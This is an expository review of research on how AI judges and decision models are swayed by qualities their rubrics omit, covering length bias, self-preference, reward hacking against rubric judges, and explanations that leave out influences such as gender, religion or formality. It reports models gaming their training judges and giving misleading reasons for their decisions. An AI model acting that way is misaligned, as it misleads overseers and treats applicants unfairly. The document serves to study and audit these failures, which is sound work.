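Of the qualities a rubric leaves out, length is the one people most often suspect of raising judges' scores. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six model configurations, three of GPT-5.6 Luna and three of Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question. Each configuration also graded all six sets of answers and two control sheets, one blank and one with the official answers, three times, for a total of 3,456 grades.

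Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, and the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. Lin concludes that length stands in for completeness, since an answer that covers more of what the question asks for is usually both longer and better. A wordier style alone did not raise a model's scores. The Sonnet answers were 2.3 times as long as the Luna answers, at about 520 characters against 230, but the two groups received almost the same average score, 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. The best and worst sets of answers both came from Luna and were about equally long.

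His conclusion is plausible, but the comparison between writers doesn't prove it. If the Sonnet answers were slightly worse, a reward for length could have raised them to the same average. No human marked the answers, so nobody knows whether the two groups were equally good.

A result on medical questions seems to conflict with Lin's. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. The same models then scored every answer on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the answers to each question from best to worst. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better. The analysis compared answers to the same question assessed by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where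 the answer appeared in the list.

In both studies, longer answers to the same question scored higher. Lin had a further comparison that counted against a reward for length itself, while the medical figure is an association that could arise whether or not judges reward length itself. Completeness was one of the five medical criteria, and a doctor's question may need a long answer. If longer answers score higher only because they are more complete, the completeness score reflects completeness, as intended. But the accuracy score partly reflects length if judges give wordy answers extra marks for accuracy.

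The exam judges were also harder to sway, because most of the questions came with an official answer. On twelve questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept any official answer, and the grades' reliability hardly changed (0.888 against 0.880, on a scale where 1 means judges are interchangeable). When he also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The medical judges had criteria but no official answers, so they had to decide for themselves what a complete answer should contain.

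### Changing the answer and scoring it again

Making an answer longer without adding content separates length from completeness. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) does this with 545 student responses to a test of personal and professional skills such as teamwork. The test is not meant to measure writing ability, so its designers regard length, spelling and vocabulary as irrelevant. In the paper's scoring system, language models extract features of a response and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5.

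| Change to the response | Average words | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| Repeat the whole response | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The effect size is the change in score divided by a standard deviation, and anything below 0.2 usually counts as very small. Adding a summary of the scenario made responses 77% longer but did not change the score, and repeating the whole response lowered it. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which the same repetition raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale, in a system built on an older kind of language model. The stock phrase did raise scores, but a promise to be respectful may be evidence of interpersonal skills, so some of that gain could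 be legitimate.

They also added random spelling errors, which made little difference until the errors affected more than about 30% of the characters. Vocabulary and sentence structure mattered slightly more. When another model rewrote the responses for different reading levels, the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest version to 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest version was also the shortest, so the rewriting may have removed some content. But if it preserved the meaning, more complex wording raised the score by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, a noticeable effect given that the test is meant to ignore such wording.

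These experiments are better evidence about length than the correlations are, because each response serves as its own comparison. But they cover only one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. The system's designers trained its regression on thousands of human ratings, which may have taught it to ignore padding. A judge given only a prompt and a rubric may behave differently. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when they were paired with unrelated questions. In Walsh and Ivan's system, by contrast, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when responses were paired with a question that tested a different skill.

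The evidence so far suggests that extra words don't automatically raise a judge's scores, and that much of the apparent effect of length comes from content. An auditor can't use these results to estimate the effect of length for another judge, so she would have to pad some of the answers that judge has scored and have it score them again.

### How judges score their own answers

The medical study gives stronger evidence that an unlisted factor, whether the judge wrote the answer, affects the answer's ranking. None of the five criteria mentions authorship, and the researchers hid the models' names. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the same answer's average rank from the other seven. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher. When the researchers removed the rubric and asked only for a ranking,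 the difference was 1.26, so the criteria did almost nothing to reduce the bias.

A judge's ranking might be biased even if its scores are not, because the judges did not have to base their rankings on their scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra may score strictly in general. If so, its preference for its own answers affected its ranking without pushing its scores for them above the other judges' scores, and an auditor who compared Terra's ranking with its scores would notice a discrepancy.

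Self-preference did affect the listed scores in the study's second part, where judges scored simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After Ansari and colleagues adjusted for how strictly each judge scored, judges still gave their own conversations rubric scores about 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations higher than other judges did.

It isn't clear what the influence was. A judge may favor its own style, which would let style affect its scores for accuracy and usefulness. It may also miss its own mistakes, because a model that has learned something false about a drug will both write it and mark it correct. That would be an error in measuring accuracy and wouldn't involve a preference for an unlisted quality. Comparing the scores with doctors' assessments might distinguish these explanations, but the doctors' review was incomplete when the study appeared.

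### When a judge ignores what the rubric omits

A judge may also neglect a quality the rubric leaves out, giving it no weight in any score. If a rubric doesn't mention factual errors, a judge that absorbs them lowers some other score, such as clarity, when it notices one, while a judge that neglects them gives the same scores whether the answer is true or false. The neglectful judge's scores can be accurate and fully explain its verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong by any standard that includes truth.

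Li and colleagues tested for what they call criteria loophole bias by altering responses to exploit gaps in the rubric. In creative writing, 15% to 29% of the altered responses gained at least half a point, depending on the judge, compared with 4% to 19% of unaltered ones. The researchers consider the effect negligible in role-playing, and it was for three ordinary models, but the success rate roughly doubled for the two reasoning models, from 15% to 30% and from 13% to 25%. If the judges had simply ignored what the rubric left out, the scores would not have changed, so the increases mean that the alterations also affected something the judges were scoring.

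Neglecting qualities the rubric leaves out does the most harm when developers use rubric scores as a training reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of yes-or-no criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge said the answer met. The researchers then checked the results with a panel of three stronger models.

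When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, the model mostly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. On the medical questions, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met, and this share rose to 65% during training. In about a fifth of the mistakes the researchers examined across all their training runs, the judge had accepted an answer on roughly the right topic when the criterion required a precise claim. These scores look contaminated, with general relevance counted as a specific fact. With a more accurate training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share was between 15% and 21% and did not grow.

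But a better judge didn't fix the rubric. The researchers compared the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions with the original, untrained one. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
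|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Most of the criteria tested whether an answer contained something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, and these had 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that penalised errors or unwanted material had only 8.6%. The trained model met more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

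Most of this looks like neglect, because the rubric gave so little weight to correctness and brevity that the judge could apply it properly and still reward a worse answer. Some absorption may also have occurred, if judges took length as a sign of completeness, but the researchers had no independent measure of completeness to check this.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their explanation correlational and trained each version of the model only once. The panel may also have its own unlisted preferences, perhaps including a dislike of long answers, so its judgment without the rubric isn't ground truth either. Still, giving the same three models a rubric reversed their overall preference, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal.

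Training on rubric scores can weaken a quality the rubric leaves out if the judge ignores it, or strengthen it if the judge lets it affect the scores for listed qualities. For example, if the judge ignores brevity, the model becomes wordier whenever that helps it meet another criterion. But the model learns to sound more confident if the judge gives assertive answers higher accuracy scores, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done. The rubric score rises in both cases, so a developer who watches only that score will think training is going well.

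A quality can decline during training even when the rubric lists it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a model for general conversation with rubrics that included criteria for conciseness. The total reward rose throughout training while the conciseness scores fell, because those criteria had little weight and the model could get more reward by adding material.

### Proposed fixes for training

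*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion earns a reward every time. In a training run without dropout on medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropout reduced the later decline and raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 3 points on a medical benchmark and 7 on a scientific one. Dropout makes listed criteria harder to exploit, but it doesn't add any that the rubric lacks.

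Xia and colleagues propose two methods, dropout and grouping. Grouping sorts the criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, and gives each dimension equal weight however many criteria it has. On a conversation benchmark, grouping raised the average result late in training from 67.4 to 72.5 and did better than dropout. On medical questions, where the rubrics were already more balanced, the two methods did about equally well.

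Their other method tries to reward qualities the rubric leaves out. It takes an overall preference score from a separate model, removes the part that the rubric's dimensions can predict, and adds the remainder to the reward as an extra dimension. The researchers report that this produces better answers than either kind of reward alone.

The remainder is the residual from a regression on the listed scores. As in the loan example, it therefore excludes any part of a missing quality that those scores reflect or happen to correlate with. It also includes any unwanted preference of the separate model, such as a bias toward flattery, which the method would reward too.

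## Do written explanations present unlisted influences as listed reasons?

A model can report every score accurately and still hide an unlisted reason in how heavily it counts those scores. Suppose the lender changes its model once more. The field now holds the applicant's true repayment ability, c, and u is +1 for a formal letter and −1 for an informal one. Half the applicants write each kind, however good they are at repaying. The rule is

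y = (2 + 0.5u)c

Repayment ability has a shifting weight, which is 2.5 for people who write formally and 1.5 for people who don't. Two applicants with the same repayment ability (c = 1) therefore score 2.5 and 1.5. If the lender approves scores above 2, only the one with the formal letter gets a loan. The rejected applicant's notice gives repayment ability as the reason, with an accurate score, although the lender approved someone who is no better at repaying.

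An auditor who regresses all the decisions on c gets a weight of 2. The R² is 0.94 because the regression line accounts for 4 of the 4.25 variance in y. The weight is correct as an average, but no applicant's score depends on it.

Measuring formality won't help her if she only adds u to the regression. A formal letter raises the score of someone with above-average repayment ability and lowers the score of someone below average. The two effects cancel, and least squares gives u a weight of zero. The rule can also be written y = 2c + 0.5uc, so she has to add the product uc. The fit is then perfect.

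The effect on decisions depends on where the lender sets its cut-off. If repayment ability follows a bell curve, a lender with a cut-off of 2 approves 21% of the people with formal letters and 9% of the others. A lender with a cut-off of zero approves the same people whichever kind of letter they write.

Written explanations rarely include numerical weights. They describe a fact as decisive, or as a concern that the applicant's strengths outweigh, and a reader can't easily tell whether the model would have used the same words about another applicant.

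### Casuistry in hiring

People also seem to change how they weigh reasons to suit a preference. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions. In one, participants chose a construction foreman from a pile of résumés. Two applicants stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. The researchers randomly decided which one was a man and which was a woman.

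The credentials were the same either way, so a participant who wanted a man for the job could say it called for whatever qualifications he had, without misstating anyone's education. Across the six studies, participants inflated the relative value of their preferred candidate's qualifications. Norton and colleagues call this casuistry and argue that it lets people look unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

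Uhlmann and Cohen reported a similar pattern in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one experiment, one applicant for police chief was streetwise and the other was well educated. Participants saw the men and women as having the same strengths, but changed which strengths they thought the job required depending on the applicants' gender. When participants had to commit to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

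Nobody could detect this from one participant's answer, because wanting an educated foreman is reasonable. Researchers can see the bias only by comparing people who saw the same credentials attached to different genders. Many published findings have failed to replicate, so these experiments are better evidence that people can do this than of how often they do it.

### Omission and substitution

Explanations can fail to report an unlisted influence in two ways. Omission means leaving the influence out. Substitution means citing a listed reason more often, or describing it differently, because of the influence.

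An explanation can omit an influence without presenting it as a listed reason. Suppose the lender's model explains each decision in a sentence and never mentions formality. If it describes the finances of formal and informal applicants in the same words but reaches different decisions, the influence of formality is in the residual. If it instead calls the same debts manageable for one applicant and alarming for the other, the influence of formality is absorbed into the stated reason, debt.

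The distinction between omission and substitution matters most for systems with a fixed schema. If a form has no field for formality, the model can't report it, so the omission rate is always 100% and only substitution is worth measuring. Most research measures omission in free prose, where the model could have mentioned the influence but didn't.

### A search for influences that models don't mention

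Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for influences of this kind. They call any systematic influence a bias, whether or not it is unfair. They tested seven models as recruiters deciding whom to interview (1,336 résumés with job descriptions), loan officers (2,500 synthetic applications) and university admissions officers (1,500 synthetic applications). Each model reasoned in writing before it answered yes or no.

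The search starts by sorting the applications into ten groups by similarity and taking three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but no decisions, and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. For each attribute, another model writes two versions of every application to be tested, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A checking model discards attributes whose edits change too much besides the attribute, which removed 42% of the candidates.

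The model under test decides on both versions. It usually gives the same answer, and the search looks at the pairs where the answer flips. An attribute counts as an influence if significantly more flips go one way than the other, after correcting for the number of attributes tested. It counts as unmentioned if no more than 30% of the responses in those flipped pairs cite it as a reason. The search starts with a small sample and doubles it at each stage, dropping unpromising attributes early, which saves about a third of the compute.

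It found 52 unmentioned influences, although many of these are different tests of the same trait, such as changing a first name or changing the pronouns. The average effect was 3.4 percentage points:

| Attribute the models favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 2.8–5.1 (5 models) | 1.5–2.8 (5 models) | 2.6–6.0 (3 models) |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 2.7–5.1 (5 models) | 2.0–6.0 (2 models) | 2.6–5.8 (4 models) |
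| Minority religion | – | 3.7 (1 model) | – |
| Fluent English | – | 2.1–4.8 (3 models) | – |
| Formal wording | – | 3.3–4.4 (2 models) | – |
| Spanish language skills | 4.0 (1 model) | – | – |

The influence we invented for the lender's model, a letter's formality, also affects a real model. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a 4.4 percentage point higher approval rate when applications were formally worded, and it cited the tone in only 2.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

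The gender and race effects all favoured women and minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the direction may partly reflect other features of the applications, and the hiring test used only software engineering jobs. The direction matters less here than the models' failure to mention the influence of gender and race.

To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain attributes and hide that it was doing so. The search caught 85% of these planted biases. When they told the model to be open about its bias, the search correctly set aside every case. The model that checked for mentions agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, and tended to err by finding mentions that the humans didn't.

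The definition of a mention is also broad enough to include attributes that a model brings up only to dismiss. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, writing that one loan applicant's heritage was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a remark could be true or a false denial, and the search doesn't distinguish the two. It also doesn't separate influences that shouldn't count from those that should, which may include a recruiter valuing Spanish.

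The search can also miss a shifting weight. It tests for an attribute that helps more applicants than it hurts, but a formal letter in the loan model helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, so its net effect on approvals could be positive, negative or zero, depending on the cut-off.

### One fact weighed in two ways

The paper's best-known example comes from Claude Sonnet 4. Two loan applications have identical finances and differ in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejects one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approves the other, concluding that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighs the same ratio. It doesn't give religion as a reason in either case. Across the whole test, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants with a minority religion, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where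 the decision flipped.

Arcuschin and colleagues print several more pairs like this:

| Model and task | What changed | Reasoning in the rejection | Reasoning in the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, loan | Casual or formal wording | A loan for a holiday is a "significant red flag" | Financial strength outweighs the purpose of the loan |
| Gemma 3 12B, loan | Frequent grammatical errors or none | The credit score is "too low to approve" | The low debt ratio is "extremely" compelling |
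| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Christopher or Christina | A test score of 1130 is a "significant hurdle" | The score may not reflect her potential |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loan | "Caucasian" or "African American" | $156,564 is suspiciously high pay for a janitor | The same pay is a "strong income level" |

The holiday loan looks like a shifting weight, because the model describes the loan's purpose correctly both times but counts it more heavily against the casual writer. The janitor's case is closer to a contaminated score, because the model seems to treat one applicant's stated income as doubtful and accept the other's. If the model had to fill in a field for income, its entry might differ between the two versions. The test score could be either, since doubting that a score reflects ability and giving it less weight read much the same in prose.

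These pairs are weak evidence of substitution. A model has to give reasons for whichever decision it made, so its explanations for a rejection and an approval would emphasise different facts even if the decision had flipped by chance. Some decisions did flip by chance, because the models answered with some randomness and each version got only one response.

In the test of formal wording, Gemma's 4.4-point effect over 1,490 pairs and the reported significance level imply that roughly 130 decisions flipped, about 97 in favour of the formal version and 32 in favour of the casual one. If formal wording never counts against anyone and chance flips are equally common in both directions, about a third of the flips in favour of the formal version were due to chance. The two explanations for the holiday loan don't show whether its flip was one of these.

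Arcuschin and colleagues carefully measured omission, but they don't count how often a model calls a debt ratio decisive for applicants of one religion and tolerable for applicants of another. Counting this across all the applications, not just the flipped ones, would show whether the unlisted attribute changes how the model uses the listed reason.

Substitution is easier to recognise when the stated reason is false. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models pairs of equally qualified résumés that differed in wording and in signs of race and gender. The correct response was to decline to choose. In some justifications, the models acknowledged that the candidates were equally qualified and then cited a false reason, such as "better formatting" for a résumé formatted much like the other.

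A reader can check formatting against the page, so it is clear that this listed reason didn't support the choice. But the researchers don't say how often this happened, and they suspect that training to give decisive answers caused it. The false reasons may have hidden an arbitrary choice rather than a preference about race or gender. When the signs of race and gender were explicit, the models wrongly chose White men less often than others (14% of the time against an average of 24%), so demographics had some effect on the choices overall, but the study doesn't connect that effect to the false reasons.

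### Labels that judges follow and don't mention

Language-model judges are easier to test, because a researcher can label an answer without changing the answer itself. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to give a short reason for each choice. After each pair they added labels, for instance dating the first text to 2025 and the second to 1950, and then asked again with the labels swapped.

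GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labelled new and 42% when it was labelled old, a shift of 30 points. The shift was 16 points for stories. Gemini's shifts were 16 points for factual answers and 4 for stories. Both judges also preferred texts labelled as human-written to texts labelled as model-written, by up to 22 points for Gemini. None of the justifications mentioned a label, and the judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

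A larger study followed, with six judges and additional labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The results for dates, from Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, are typical:

| Judge | Stories: shift towards "new", in points | Stories: justifications that mention the date | Factual answers: justifications that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
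| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 0% |

These judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but a shift of 71 points with no mention at all is hard to dismiss. Gemma and Qwen did mention dates when judging factual answers, where a text from 1950 might be out of date, but the labels still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. When they judged stories, they almost never mentioned dates, though the dates still influenced their verdicts. So an auditor can't assume that a judge that discloses an influence on one task will disclose it on another.

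The mention rates cover every justification, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. If a date changes 30 verdicts in 100, an honest judge has no reason to mention it in the other 70, so a mention rate of 30% might reflect complete honesty. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at flipped decisions. A rate of zero would still be zero if only changed verdicts were counted.

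Both studies asked for brief reasons, which may have encouraged the judges to leave things out. Both also report only whether the judges mentioned the label, not whether they cited listed reasons in its place. The judges cited clarity and completeness, but a judge choosing between two answers would cite those qualities with or without a label. To show substitution, the studies would have to find that a judge praises an answer's clarity more often when it is labelled new than when the same answer is labelled old. They collected the justifications needed for that comparison but don't report it.

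### Comparing a concept's effect with how often it is cited

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure the stated reasons as well as the missing ones. They break a question into concepts, such as the candidates' ages, genders and skills, and calculate two numbers for each concept.

The causal effect is how much the model's answers change when an edit changes that concept and leaves everything else alone. If P is the model's distribution of answers, x is the original question and x′ is an edited version, then

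causal effect = average over edits of D(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. An edit that moves the model from a 90–10 split between two answers to a 50–50 split has an effect of 0.51.

The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation, across concepts, between this share and the concept's actual effect on the answer. Faithfulness is high when the model often cites the concepts that affect its answers and rarely cites the others.

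They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 answers to each version of a question. One of the stereotype questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model has to say who is incompetent or answer "undetermined":

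| Model | Men's tasks: causal effect | Men's tasks: cited | Men's wealth: causal effect | Men's wealth: cited | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 100% | 0.28 | 2% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 100% | 0.64 | 0% | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 55% | 0.03 | 10% | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which hardly affected its answer, and never cited their wealth, which affected it a great deal. It usually answered "undetermined", and its explanations gave the ambiguity of the question as the reason. But when the researchers removed the words about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught it to avoid judging people by social group. That influence may have been good, but the explanations presented it as ambiguity in the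 question.

The same pattern appeared on medical questions, where social bias was not involved. In a case about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32). Claude never cited her mental state but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Average faithfulness on the medical questions was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude, with wide margins of error.

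The method detects reasons that a model cites without using, as well as influences it omits, but it doesn't quite measure substitution. Across the stereotype questions, both GPT models cited people's behaviour almost regardless of how much it mattered to their answers. That looks more like a habit than a response to a hidden influence, and a model with such a habit would cite behaviour just as often without the influence. The faithfulness score can't distinguish habit from substitution because it averages the citations over all versions of a question.

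In a closer example at the start of the paper, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. It never cited gender. In one explanation it favoured the younger candidate for her problem-solving skills, and in another, after the swap, it favoured the older one for her age and experience. Norton and colleagues' participants did something very similar with education and experience.

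The share of explanations that cited age rose from 62% to 72% after the swap. This is the right kind of comparison for detecting substitution, because it shows how often the model cited a listed reason before and after an unlisted one changed. But with only about a hundred answers to each version, a ten-point difference could easily be chance. The figure also doesn't separate explanations that count age in a candidate's favour from any that count it against, and in casuistry that direction changes.

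Detecting a shifting weight would also require changing two concepts together. In the loan example, an auditor would measure the effect of repayment ability in formal letters and again in informal ones. Matton and colleagues change one concept at a time, but suggest changing several together in future work to handle correlated concepts.

### Reasoning by criteria, and fixing the evidence first

If a judge chooses first and finds reasons afterwards, making it reason first might help. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared two ways of doing this against a judge that gives its verdict directly.

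In the first, the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding which of two summaries is better. In the second, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and is not allowed to give a verdict yet. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each summary using only the notes. The verdict comes from adding up the scores, which are weighted equally unless the prompt sets other weights.

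Most of the tests used pairs of summaries with the same content in different words, so that a good judge would call a tie. The researchers added false labels about who had written each summary and later revealed the true ones. In a separate test they padded one summary with redundant text:

| Method | Verdicts changed after learning the true labels | Shift towards the padded summary, in points | Explanations whose language matched the padding |
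|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 76–85% | 4–11 | 30–55% |
| Criterion by criterion | 76–82% | 9–14 | 48–70% |
| Evidence locked first | 5–22% | 0–2 | 15–26% |

The ranges cover five small open models. Making the judge go through the criteria barely reduced the effect of the labels and increased the effect of padding. It also increased the effect of a confident tone. When the researchers rewrote one summary to sound more confident, the shift was 4 to 11 points for a direct verdict, 8 to 14 with criteria and 0 to 2 with locked evidence. Tapwal and colleagues think that a confident tone earns extra credit under criteria such as fluency. If so, a rubric gives an unlisted quality more ways to affect the judge's report.

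The last column of the table comes closest in this research to measuring substitution directly. The researchers wanted to know whether judges reward length and then describe it as "detail", or reward confidence and describe it as "precision". They used software that compares the meaning of texts to find explanations that tended to do this. They also compared explanations of the same pair when the verdict had not changed. This avoids the problem with Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, where opposite verdicts need opposite reasons. With padding, explanations changed most under the criterion-by-criterion method and least with locked evidence.

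These measurements are crude, because a score for similarity in meaning can show that an explanation changed but not which reason replaced which. In the tests with labels, the paper reports a distance of about 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations of unchanged verdicts. By the paper's formula, the two explanations would be closer to opposites than to unrelated texts, which is hard to believe of two comments on the same summaries. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

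Locking the evidence made ties much more common. With the labels hidden, judges called a tie in about 82% to 94% of cases, compared with almost none for direct verdicts. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that nearly always calls a tie has few verdicts left to shift, and it might miss a real difference between two summaries. Ties can't be the whole explanation, though, because judges that reasoned by criteria called a tie in 71% to 84% of cases and were still the most easily swayed by padding.

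Fixing the weights in advance, as this method does by default, prevents the kind of shift that Uhlmann and Cohen found when people decided what a job required after seeing who had applied. It gives less protection against labels influencing the scores. The judge can see the labels while it writes its notes, so a label can still affect which sentences it quotes and how it describes them. Locking the notes would then preserve the error.

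## How can an auditor detect an unlisted reason inside a listed one?

An auditor who has only the lender's decisions (y) and reported scores (s) does not know which of three loan models produced them. In the accurate-field model, the score is true repayment ability (s = c) and the rule is y = 2c + u. In the contaminated model, s = c + 0.5u and y = 2s. In the shifting-weight model, s = c and y = (2 + 0.5u)c. Six tests can help her distinguish these models. One needs only the lender's records, while the others need reference scores or permission to run the model again.

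### Inspecting the residual

The auditor regresses the decisions on the reported scores and studies the variation that the regression doesn't explain. Some of this may be chance, so she should submit a sample of applications several times and see how much the decisions vary. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) ran this check on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rated how well freelancers matched projects on a ten-point scale. Only about 2.5% of the freelancer-project pairs got different ratings across three runs. A weighted sum of the freelancers' attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in ratings, so chance explains little of the other 10%.

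A random forest, which can combine attributes in much more complicated ways, accounted for 93%. The researchers measured this on the data they had used to fit the forest, which inflates the figure. Still, an auditor should try a flexible method too, or she may mistake an unusual way of combining listed reasons for an unlisted one.

An auditor can also plot the residuals, which suggest a shifting weight if they fan out at both ends. In the accurate-field model, the regression leaves 11% of the variance unexplained, and if both quantities follow bell curves, the residuals are equally spread out at every level of repayment ability. In the shifting-weight model, it leaves 6%, and the residual is 0.5uc, so its size grows as c moves away from zero. An applicant with c = 0.1 is only 0.05 above or below the line, while one with c = 2 is a full point away.

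The contaminated model leaves no residual, so it passes this test perfectly.

### Predicting decisions from the whole input

To catch contamination, the auditor needs reference scores. She asks how well they predict the decisions, and whether the rest of the application improves the prediction. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, developed a measure that suits this purpose. They wanted to know how much of the predictable variation in people's behaviour an economic theory captures, and they defined

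completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an average prediction error. E_naive is the error of a crude guess, such as predicting the average for everyone. E_theory is the error of the theory's predictions, and E_best is the error of the best possible prediction from the available information. The auditor can estimate the schema's completeness by treating a prediction from the reference scores as the theory and the whole application as the available information.

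An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a theory's completeness. A leading theory of how people value lotteries made large errors but was 95% complete, because people's valuations vary in ways that nobody could predict from the lottery. The best model of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

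The same correction helps when a language model's answers are partly random. Suppose the accurate-field model adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each decision. The total variance is then 8, and a regression on repayment ability leaves an error of 1.75, so R² falls from 0.89 to 0.78. But no prediction can have an error below 1, so completeness is (8 − 1.75) / (8 − 1), which is still 0.89.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best possible prediction by grouping identical cases and taking the average outcome in each group. This is impossible for loan letters, since no two are the same. They note that a machine-learning predictor can replace these averages, but it may be less accurate than the best possible prediction and so make the theory look more complete than it is. An auditor of an AI system can do better by submitting the same application many times and using the average decision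 as the best prediction.

The auditor can detect contamination by calculating completeness twice, once with the reported scores and once with the reference scores. For the contaminated model, completeness is 100% with the reported scores and 89% with the reference scores. The 11-point difference is the part of formality's influence that repayment ability cannot predict. For each of the other two models, both calculations give the same result (89% for the model with an accurate field, 94% for the one with a shifting weight).

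Errors in the reference scores can produce a similar gap. If the scores contain random error with a variance of 0.25, they will be only 71% complete for the accurate-field model, and the auditor might wrongly attribute the gap to contamination. Averaging several independent reference scores for each applicant would shrink a gap caused by random error, but not one caused by contamination.

An auditor can get good reference scores by writing the documents and so knowing what each one contains. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs, starting from a résumé with every required qualification and then removing some or adding others. Four language models filled in a rubric, marking each qualification as present, absent or unclear. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, the rubrics detected the removals between 26% and 87% of the time,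 depending on the model.

A model filling in a rubric may credit an applicant with a qualification that the résumé doesn't list. This is absorption if the résumé's other strengths influenced the rating, but not if the model simply misread the résumé. The auditor can check whether these false credits are more common on résumés that are stronger in other ways.

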